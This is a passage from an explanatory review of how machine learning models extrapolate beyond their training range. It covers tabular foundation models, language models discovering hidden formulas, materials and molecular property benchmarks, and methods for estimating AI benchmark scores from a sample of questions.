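The tabular methods also ran with fixed settings, so tuning might have helped them. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* provides some evidence on this. It compares four tabular foundation models with six other methods, each tried with 25 settings, on data from 316 physics equations. The extrapolation queries came from outside the box of training inputs, up to twice its half-width from the center. With 2,000 training rows, TabPFN-3 still had the best average rank outside the box, 8.47 out of 26 entries, against 9.85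 for the best tuned competitor, a Gaussian process.

Tuning therefore didn't change which method came first. However, a method can rank first without being accurate, and the researchers describe the models as converging on a common failure outside the box. They also chose the settings using held-out rows from inside the box, which favors settings that interpolate well. Tuning on the edge of the training data might have helped more.

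The experiments also used only one sampling seed. Every result for 128 rows comes from the same draw of rows from each table, so the published intervals reflect differences between tables but not between draws. This hardly matters for the largest gaps, such as PySR's lead over TabPFN of 68.3 points on high queries, with an interval from 59.9 to 76.5. It matters more for the exact number of tables PySR solved, because a different draw or a different search could easily add or remove a few.

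There is good evidence that TabPFN's assumptions are wrong for many of these rules, but it is less clear which assumptions are at fault. One candidate is the assumption that data are noisy, since the developers included noise in the synthetic tables used for pretraining. An 80% prediction interval should contain about 80% of the true values. In the physics experiments, on noiseless data within the training range, the intervals of both TabPFN versions contained nearly 100% with 200 or more rows. The intervals were too wide, as they would be if the predictions allowed for noise that wasn't there. But TabICLv2 also trained on noisy synthetic tables, and its intervals were only slightly too wide.

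Another possibility is that the synthetic tables contain too few rules like these. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) finds that tabular foundation models generally do relatively better on a task when their synthetic data include similar tasks. But the models it compares also differ in design and training, so it can't show that the synthetic data are the cause. A direct test would train the same network twice, once with many exact arithmetic rules among its synthetic tables and once without.

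### Newer models

The versions of TabPFN in these experiments are no longer current. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) introduced a larger model that accepts up to a million rows and is also trained only on synthetic tables. Prior Labs says the default is now TabPFN-3.5. Cheng and colleagues tested neither of these newer models. The physics experiments included TabPFN-3, which interpolated well but extrapolated poorly.

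Some of the difficulty may come from how TabPFN prepares its inputs. Prior Labs' *Add v3 OOD checkpoints + README rows* describes variants of TabPFN-3, intended for out-of-distribution data, that have the same weights as the standard model but transform the columns differently. Results from the default settings may therefore underestimate how well the network can predict above the training range.

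The choice of language model leaves a bigger gap in the evidence. GPT-OSS-120B dates from 2025 and was prompted to return only numbers, with no tools. A model that can run Python could fit a quadratic or start a symbolic regression, and those methods already solve most of the school arithmetic tables. A current model with Python would probably score well above 39.2%, but this experiment can't show how far above.

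*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 language models could find hidden laws, giving them Python and up to 30 turns for each. Each hidden law was a published scientific formula with a changed structure, such as an extra term, so remembering the original was not enough. The models chose which inputs to try and received slightly noisy outputs. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of 118 problems, and in 39% of the 46 problems where no model could recall the published formula beforehand.

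The other models did much worse, and the average over all 14 was about 12%. In the problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, every model found the published formula, but none found the complete hidden law. This tests rule-finding rather than extrapolation, because a model could query any inputs in the allowed range, including those with the highest outputs. The results suggest that the best new models can find many unfamiliar rules, though not reliably.

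Language models can also guide a search for formulas instead of predicting numbers. *InsightSR* (2026) does this with Qwen-3.5 27B, a fairly small model, and recovers 95% of a standard set of physics equations exactly. The language model may have memorized many of these equations during training. On a benchmark designed to be less familiar, the system's accuracy ranged from 41% in physics to 92% in materials science.

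*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) uses a simpler task. A prompt lists values of a function on the integers from 0 to 15, such as f(3) = 9 and f(7) = 2, and then asks for f(9). If applying the function twice returns the original number, the answer is 3. Leading language models moved toward the right kind of function as the prompt listed more values, but they did worse than a small network trained for this task. The researchers point out that the comparison favors the small network because they tested it on the same distribution it had trained on.

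### Harder tasks instead of larger outputs

A benchmark can have an "extrapolation" split with no outputs beyond the training range. *CELLARC* (Lžičař, 2025) uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells where a fixed rule sets each cell's new color based only on its own color and those of its neighbors. The solver sees five rows before and after a change and must predict the result for a sixth. Most of the solvers are networks trained on about 95,000 such tasks with different rules.

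The interpolation test contains 1,000 tasks similar to the training tasks. The extrapolation test contains the 1,000 hardest, chosen by three measures. One is coverage, the share of neighborhoods in the sixth row that also appear in the five examples. The others measure how active the rule is and how varied its patterns are. Low coverage and high activity and variety make a task harder. In both tests, the score is the share of cells predicted correctly:

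| Solver | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (100 tasks from each test) | 62.3% | 48.1% |
| Transformer with 10 million parameters | 58.0% | 32.4% |
| Lookup table | 52.5% | 29.8% |
| Always the most common color | 50.4% | 28.2% |
| Random colors | 29.7% | 17.6% |

The lookup table records what each neighborhood in the five examples turned into and makes a simple guess for any neighborhood that doesn't appear there. It doesn't use the 95,000 training tasks, so a difference between training and test tasks can't affect it. Yet its score fell by 22.7 points, almost as much as the transformer's 25.6, and the score for random guessing fell by 12.1. Most of the transformer's drop could therefore come from the test tasks being harder and giving less information, rather than from a failure to generalize to a new distribution.

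Whether the examples contain enough information again depends on the solver's assumptions. With three colors, numbered 0 to 2, and three cells in each neighborhood, there are 27 possible neighborhoods, and a lookup table needs an example of each one. In a totalistic rule, the new color depends only on the sum of the cells, which can take seven values. A solver that assumes the rule is totalistic therefore needs only seven examples, one for each sum, to fill in the neighborhoods it has never seen.

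Totalistic rules make up 87% of the extrapolation test but only 24% of the training tasks. Lžičař acknowledges that this ties difficulty to particular kinds of rule. On the same 100 extrapolation tasks, GPT-5 scored 48.1% and the transformer scored 28.1%, although the two were almost level on interpolation. This is good evidence that GPT-5 is better at inferring a local rule from incomplete examples. But the answers use the same few colors in both tests, so CellARC provides no evidence about numerical outputs above a training range.

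### When correct answers come from the wrong formula

In the first AIME problem of 2024, a walker covers a fixed distance and also spends some time in a coffee shop. At speed s the outing takes T₁ hours, shop included, and at speed s + Δ it takes T₂ hours. How many minutes does it take at speed s + ½? The table's numeric inputs are the distance d, the difference Δ and the two times. The speed s is not among them and has to be worked out first:

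s = ½ (−Δ + √(Δ² + 4dΔ/(T₁ − T₂))).

In the original problem, d is 9 km, Δ is 2 km/h, and the times are 4 hours and 2.4 hours. The square root is √49 = 7, so s is 2.5 km/h. The walk then takes 3.6 hours, which leaves 24 minutes for the shop. At 3 km/h, the walk takes 3 hours, so the answer is 204 minutes with the shop stop included.

None of the formula-fitting methods that Cheng and colleagues tried could produce a formula containing a square root. But on this table, mentioned earlier, the quadratic in the inputs and their reciprocals got 20 of the 26 high queries right (76.9%) and 25 of the 26 random ones. TabPFN v2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B got none of the high queries right.

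The polynomial could do this because the program draws from a small set of values: six speeds from 1.5 to 6.5 km/h, three values of Δ, and shop times in steps of 6 minutes. The polynomial has about 40 different terms, enough to stay within half a minute of the true answer at most of these points. Cheng and colleagues' sorting procedure even classified the table as rational, although the program takes a square root.

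Correct answers therefore show only that a model agrees with the rule to within rounding on the inputs tested, not that it has found the rule. Answering every high query correctly is stronger evidence than answering 20 of 26, but it isn't conclusive. In seven of the school arithmetic tables, GPT-OSS-120B got every high query right but missed some or all of the random ones. The two tests used different example rows, so it may have found the rule from one set and not from the other.

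A tester can read a formula and compare it with the program that generated the table. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) scores both predictions and formulas, and finds that predictions can stay accurate even when the formula splits the true equation into terms that don't match it. Huang and colleagues also judged formulas on more than fit. On a nuclear-physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

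A network has no formula to read, so the only practical way to check it is with more queries. The program behind each TabularMath table can easily generate them. For the walker, a tester could use speeds between the six in the table, or speeds well above 6.5 km/h. The formula with the square root would still be exact at those speeds, while the polynomial would probably start to give wrong answers.

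## Experiments on materials, molecules and AI benchmark scores

In TabularMath, a program can supply the right answer to any new query. A chemist has to make a new material or run a long calculation to learn how it behaves, so a good prediction would save much more work. The prediction also has to go above the training range, because the chemist wants a material better than any known one, such as a superconductor that works at a higher temperature.

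### Exact calculations with missing inputs

Many targets in materials databases come from density functional theory, a method that calculates a material's properties from the quantum mechanics of its electrons. Given the same atoms, positions and settings, it produces the same answer every time. But many models are given only the composition, meaning the proportions of the elements. Diamond is much harder than graphite, but both are pure carbon, so no function of composition can predict the hardness of both correctly.

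When several crystals share a composition, Xiong and colleagues keep only the one with the lowest formation energy, and Segal and colleagues do much the same. Each composition then has one target, so the table looks deterministic. However, the rule that links composition to target includes finding the most stable arrangement of the atoms, which is not among the model's inputs. The correct target can also change when someone adds a more stable crystal to the database.

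Other targets, such as the strength of steels, are laboratory measurements and also contain noise. Some of the errors above the cut-off therefore come from the data rather than the model, as they did with the shop's missing tax column.

### Finding the best materials without predicting their values

Xiong and colleagues tested five models on the formation energies of 18,274 compounds. They compared ordinary cross-validation with forward cross-validation, which always tests on targets above the training range, using 100 folds for both. Exploration accuracy is the share of queries predicted at or above the largest training target:

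| Model | Mean error, ordinary (eV per atom) | Mean error, forward (eV per atom) | Exploration accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest row | 0.218 | 0.248 | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.093 | 0.192 | 0% |
| Neural network on composition | 0.079 | 0.113 | 21% |
| Image network on a periodic-table grid | 0.109 | 0.161 | 6% |
| Crystal-graph network | 0.124 | 0.112 | 29% |

The forest's inability to predict above the largest training target explains only part of the doubling in its error. The reported scores correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.07 eV in the energies. Xiong and colleagues removed values more than five standard deviations out, so the energies span at most about 10.7 eV. Averaged over 99 rounds, the query's energy was therefore no more than about 0.11 eV above the largest training target. Since the forest's average error was 0.19 eV, its predictions must have been at least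 about 0.08 eV below that target on average.

By the same calculation, always predicting the largest training target would have done about as well as the best of the five models, or better. With 100 folds, forward cross-validation tests only a small step beyond the training data, and even there these models were not reliable. On two other properties, the band gap and the critical temperature of superconductors, no model had an exploration accuracy above 3.3%.

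Kauwe, Graser and colleagues (2019) reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Can Machine Learning Find Extraordinary Materials?* They called a material extraordinary if it was in the top 1% for a property, and they trained models on part of the other 99%. For all six calculated properties, the models found about three quarters of the extraordinary materials. Typically, more than half of the materials the models picked were extraordinary.

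Both results can be true, even of a single model. Suppose a database contains 10,000 materials, 100 of them extraordinary, and a model never predicts a value above its training range. A chemist who asks for every material predicted to break the record gets an empty list, and the exploration accuracy is 0%. The chemist can instead take the 150 materials with the highest predictions, which only requires the model to rank materials well. If 75 of these are extraordinary, the model has found three quarters of the extraordinary materials with a precision of 50%, compared with 1% for a random choice.

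This also helps explain why Kauwe and colleagues got far fewer false positives from classification than from regression. A classifier only has to separate the best materials from the rest, so it doesn't need accurate values across the whole scale.

The two studies also used different models. According to Segal and colleagues, the strongest method in Kauwe and colleagues' study was ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It can predict values above its training range. But when Segal and colleagues ran it on the same six properties and held out the top 5%, it classified at most 18% of the materials with high values as high, and none for the band gap. The success that Kauwe and colleagues report therefore probably came more from ranking materials correctly than from predicting their values accurately.

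### One-feature formulas against black boxes

A simple model might do as well as complex ones on unfamiliar data if the complex ones lose much of their accuracy there. Muckley, Saal and colleagues tested this in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (2022), using nine datasets that ranged from the melting points of compounds to the weights of fish. For each split, they generated 500,000 candidate features by raising columns to various powers and multiplying a few of them together. They kept the candidate that correlated best with the targets in a validation set and fitted a straight line to it.

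For the strength of concrete, one such feature was

√cement × age^(1/4) / (√(fine aggregate) × water^(3/2)).

An engineer can read from this that concrete gets stronger with age and weaker with more water.

Muckley and colleagues compared these lines with random forests and neural networks that used all the original columns. They measured error as a share of the test targets' standard deviation. On random splits, the median error was 0.67 for the lines and 0.33 for the other models. When they held out whole clusters of similar rows, the medians were 0.81 and 0.77, and the lines had the lower error in about 40% of the comparisons.

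Holding out clusters instead of random samples made the linear models slightly worse and more than doubled the error of the black-box models. Neither result is good, since an error of 0.77 corresponds to an R² of only 0.41. The linear models also had an advantage, because their features were chosen with the help of a validation cluster that the black-box models didn't use. The study shows that an advantage on a random split can almost disappear on a harder one, but it can't show which model would do better on high target values, because holding out clusters tests unfamiliar inputs.

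### Gains and costs of transduction

Segal and colleagues tested bilinear transduction, which predicts a row's value from a known row and the difference between the two, on 12 properties of solids and four of molecules. Among the materials in the top 5%, it had the lowest average error for 14 of the 16 properties, although several of these leads were smaller than the statistical uncertainty. The exceptions were band gap and thermal expansion in AFLOW, a database of calculated properties. CrabNet, a neural network that takes compositions as input, did slightly better on both.

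The largest gain was in predicting the energy change when a molecule dissolves in water. Transduction's error was about a fifth of the next best method's, and it correctly identified 78% of the molecules with high values, compared with 6% for the next best. The dataset has 643 molecules, so these percentages correspond to about 25 and 2 of the 32 high-value molecules.

For the solids, transduction recognized an average of 18% of the high materials, three times CrabNet's 6%, but it still missed most of them. For the yield strength of steels, no method recognized any high materials.

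The steel results again show that a model can rank materials well while getting their values wrong. On extrapolative precision, the ranking score described earlier, transduction scored 0.67 and every other method scored zero. The dataset has only 312 steels, so the score depends on a selection of about ten.

Random selection would have an extrapolative precision of about 0.03. Transduction had the highest score outright for ten of the 16 properties, with values from 0.20 to 0.83. On thermal conductivity, it scored 0.09, below ridge regression's 0.15. On elastic anisotropy, which describes how much a crystal's stiffness depends on direction, it scored 0.03, no better than chance.

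On ordinary materials, whose values fall within the training range, the method's error was 1.2 to 3 times CrabNet's for all 12 properties of solids. A chemist screening for record values may accept this, but someone who needs accurate values for typical materials should not.

The comparison also favors transduction somewhat. For the AFLOW properties, Segal and colleagues tried several network sizes and reported the one with the lowest error on the high materials themselves, though they found that size mattered little. They also note that the method's mathematical guarantees concern unfamiliar inputs and may not fully apply to unfamiliar outputs.

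### Which molecular properties models can extrapolate

BOOM, the benchmark that holds out molecules with rare property values, covers ten calculated properties and 15 models. The best model's average error on molecules with rare values was three times its error on ordinary ones, and no model did well on every property. The weaker models mostly produced the S-shaped plots described earlier.

The results depended heavily on the property. Some models predicted extreme values of density, heat of formation, heat capacity and zero-point energy (the vibrational energy a molecule keeps even at absolute zero) about as well as ordinary ones. None did well on the dipole moment, the energies of the highest filled and lowest empty electron levels, or the gap between those levels.

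One likely reason is that heat capacity and zero-point energy are roughly sums over a molecule's atoms and bonds. A model that has learned what each part contributes can add up more or larger contributions than it saw in training, as boosted trees did with gift wrapping and express delivery. The energy of an electron level depends on the whole molecule, so it can't be calculated by adding up parts.

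Antoniuk and colleagues suggest that the models fail on these properties because their inputs don't describe the electrons explicitly. This is plausible for models that take a molecule as a string of text. But some of the models receive the three-dimensional positions of the atoms, which are almost all the information the quantum calculation needs. These models would have to learn something close to the calculation itself.

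The form of the input still seems to matter. For density, the average error on rare molecules was about twice the ordinary error for models that use three-dimensional positions, six times the ordinary error for models that use graphs of atoms and bonds, and seven times for models that use text. These groups also differ in how their networks are built, so the inputs may not explain the whole difference.

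### Does pretraining help?

Chemical foundation models first train on very large collections of molecules written as text, learning to fill in missing symbols, and then train on the property of interest. Antoniuk and colleagues compared three of these models with and without this pretraining. Pretraining reduced the error on ordinary molecules by 31% for ChemBERTa, 35% for MoLFormer and 12% for Regression Transformer. It barely changed the error on rare molecules, and binned R², which scores the two tails separately, fell by 39% for ChemBERTa and 53% for MoLFormer.

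Regression Transformer also had a problem unrelated to chemistry. It generates its answers digit by digit, and for a true value of 0.913 it produced 00913, with a zero in place of the decimal point.

Pretraining on another property sometimes worked better. Antoniuk and colleagues trained Chemprop on one calculated property and then on a second. Errors on rare molecules fell when the two properties were strongly correlated and rose when the correlation was below 0.35. But the first stage included every molecule, even those held out of the second, so the network had already been trained on a value closely related to the answer for each test molecule. This would help a chemist who has such values, but it isn't evidence that the network can extrapolate without them.

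Another way to use pretraining is to leave the pretrained network unchanged. In *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026) took three networks pretrained on simulations of molecules on catalyst surfaces and used them only to turn each crystal into a list of numbers. Support vector regression, a much simpler method, then learned to predict formation energy from those numbers. For comparison, they trained one network end to end, so that all its layers adapted to the new task.

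Their main dataset combines 188 layered crystals with 48 elements that can sit between the layers, which gives 9,024 compounds. They trained on compounds with energies between −1.7 and 0.1 eV per atom and tested on compounds above and below that range. The simple regressor had an RMSE of 0.205 and an R² of 0.975, compared with 0.378 and 0.914 for the end-to-end network.

The R² of 0.975 makes the extrapolation look better than it is. On a random split, the same method had an RMSE of 0.055 and an R² of 0.995, so in extrapolation its error was nearly four times as large, but its R² was only 0.02 lower. The extrapolation test set pools two distant tails, which inflates R², as explained earlier. If that test set had the same variance as the random split, an RMSE of 0.205 would give an R² of about 0.93. The end-to-end network had an R² of 0.914 even though its predictions stayed close to the training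 range.

A second test is more convincing because it separates the queries above the training range from the rest. Sugiura and Mizoguchi trained on alloys that were in the Materials Project database in 2018 and tested on alloys added by 2021. The training energies went up to 1.575 eV per atom and the test energies up to 4.416:

| Method | RMSE within the training range | RMSE above it |
|---|---|---|
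| Frozen networks and simple regressor | 0.151 | 0.881 |
| Standard descriptors and simple regressor | 0.240 | 2.262 |
| End-to-end network | 0.332 | 2.778 |

The simple regressor did badly with standard descriptors, so the pretrained features were essential. Even the best method had almost six times as much error above the range as within it. The overall scores imply that about 9% of the test alloys were above the range, but these account for roughly three quarters of the best method's squared error.

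Sugiura and Mizoguchi's evidence supports the claim that, on these crystals, a simple regressor on frozen features extrapolated much better than one network trained end to end. Their conclusion that end-to-end training keeps a network's output within the training range is too general, because ReLU networks can continue a linear trend, and some of the networks that Xiong and colleagues trained predicted values above their largest training target. Sugiura and Mizoguchi's comparison also used three frozen networks but only one trained end to end, and using three improved the results.

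This result doesn't contradict BOOM. Sugiura and Mizoguchi used networks pretrained on calculated energies. Predicting those is closer to predicting formation energy than filling in missing symbols in a text is to predicting a molecule's properties. They also froze the networks after pretraining, whereas BOOM's models kept training. The two studies don't show which difference matters more, but running BOOM's models with frozen features would be an easy way to find out.

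### Predicting the scores of stronger AI models

An AI benchmark also has a target that follows a fixed rule. If sᵢ is 1 when a model answers question i correctly and 0 when it doesn't, its score on N questions is

y = (s₁ + … + s_N)/N.

Running every question in a benchmark can be expensive, so researchers estimate the full score from a few of them. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, compare several ways to do this. Their own method selects questions that are informative about a model's overall score without duplicating each other. It then uses models whose full scores are known to fit a regression that predicts the full score from the answers to single questions and pairs of questions.

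In most of their experiments, the fitted models and the test models have a similar range of ability. For one set of experiments, they instead fitted each method to 30 language models from the weaker half of a public leaderboard and tested it on the top 30%. This is an output-based split in which each row is an AI model. The errors below are RMSEs in percentage points, averaged over seven benchmarks, with 10% of the questions used:

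| Method | Similar models | Top 30%, fitted on the weaker half |
|---|---|---|
| Selected questions and regression | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| Weighted average of representative questions | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| Weighted average combined with a model of question difficulty | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Plain average of random questions | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Random questions with a correction | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The method that was most accurate for similar models had six times the error on stronger ones. Random sampling, the simplest method, had nearly the same error on both and beat every alternative except the one that adds a correction to random sampling. The difference between those two was within the statistical uncertainty.

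The regression also ranked the stronger models less accurately. It put about 24% of pairs in the wrong order among them, compared with about 8% among similar models, while random sampling got about 12% wrong in both cases. Even when fitted on the weakest 70% of models, so that the test models started where the fitted ones stopped, the regression still had an error of 8.6 points.

Random sampling is so stable because it uses the same rule that defines the score, which is averaging over questions. The average over a random tenth of the questions is an unbiased estimate of the full score, whether the model is weak or strong. If a model can answer 85% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, a random 100 give an estimate with a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points.

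The regression has to be fitted to results from the weaker models. A question that all 30 of them got wrong does not distinguish between them, so the method leaves it out, even though a stronger model can pull ahead on such questions. The regression relies instead on questions of medium difficulty for the weaker models, and a stronger model may answer nearly all of these correctly. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using their selected questions for models much better or worse than the fitted ones, and note that the method tends to underestimate scores near the top.

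The corrected method also learns from weaker models, but in a safer way. It uses their answers to predict which questions the new model will get right, and then adjusts the plain average:

estimate = a + (1 − n/N)(b − c).

Here a is the new model's average score on the n sampled questions, b is its average predicted score on the other questions, and c is its average predicted score on the sampled ones. Suppose a model gets 88% of 100 sampled questions right, and its predicted scores average 86% on those questions and 83% on the other 900. The sample was probably a little too easy, and the estimate becomes 88 − 0.9 × 3 = 85.3%. If the predictions are all too low by the same amount, the error cancels in b − c.

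Forecasting the score of a model that doesn't exist yet is harder than these experiments, because every method in the comparison had the stronger model's answers to 10% of the questions, and a forecaster has none. The forecaster therefore can't use the two methods that held up best and has to extend a trend in scores, for example against release date or computing power. The forecast then depends on the assumed curve, as the predictions for x² did. The maximum score of 100% limits the error but doesn't show how soon a model will reach it.

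A forecaster can still use the same kind of split to check a method before relying on it, by hiding the strongest 30% of existing models, fitting the method to the rest and seeing how far its predictions fall short. A method that underestimates the hidden models will probably underestimate new ones too. Once a new model is available, running it on a few hundred random questions is likely to give a better estimate than a regression fitted to weaker models.
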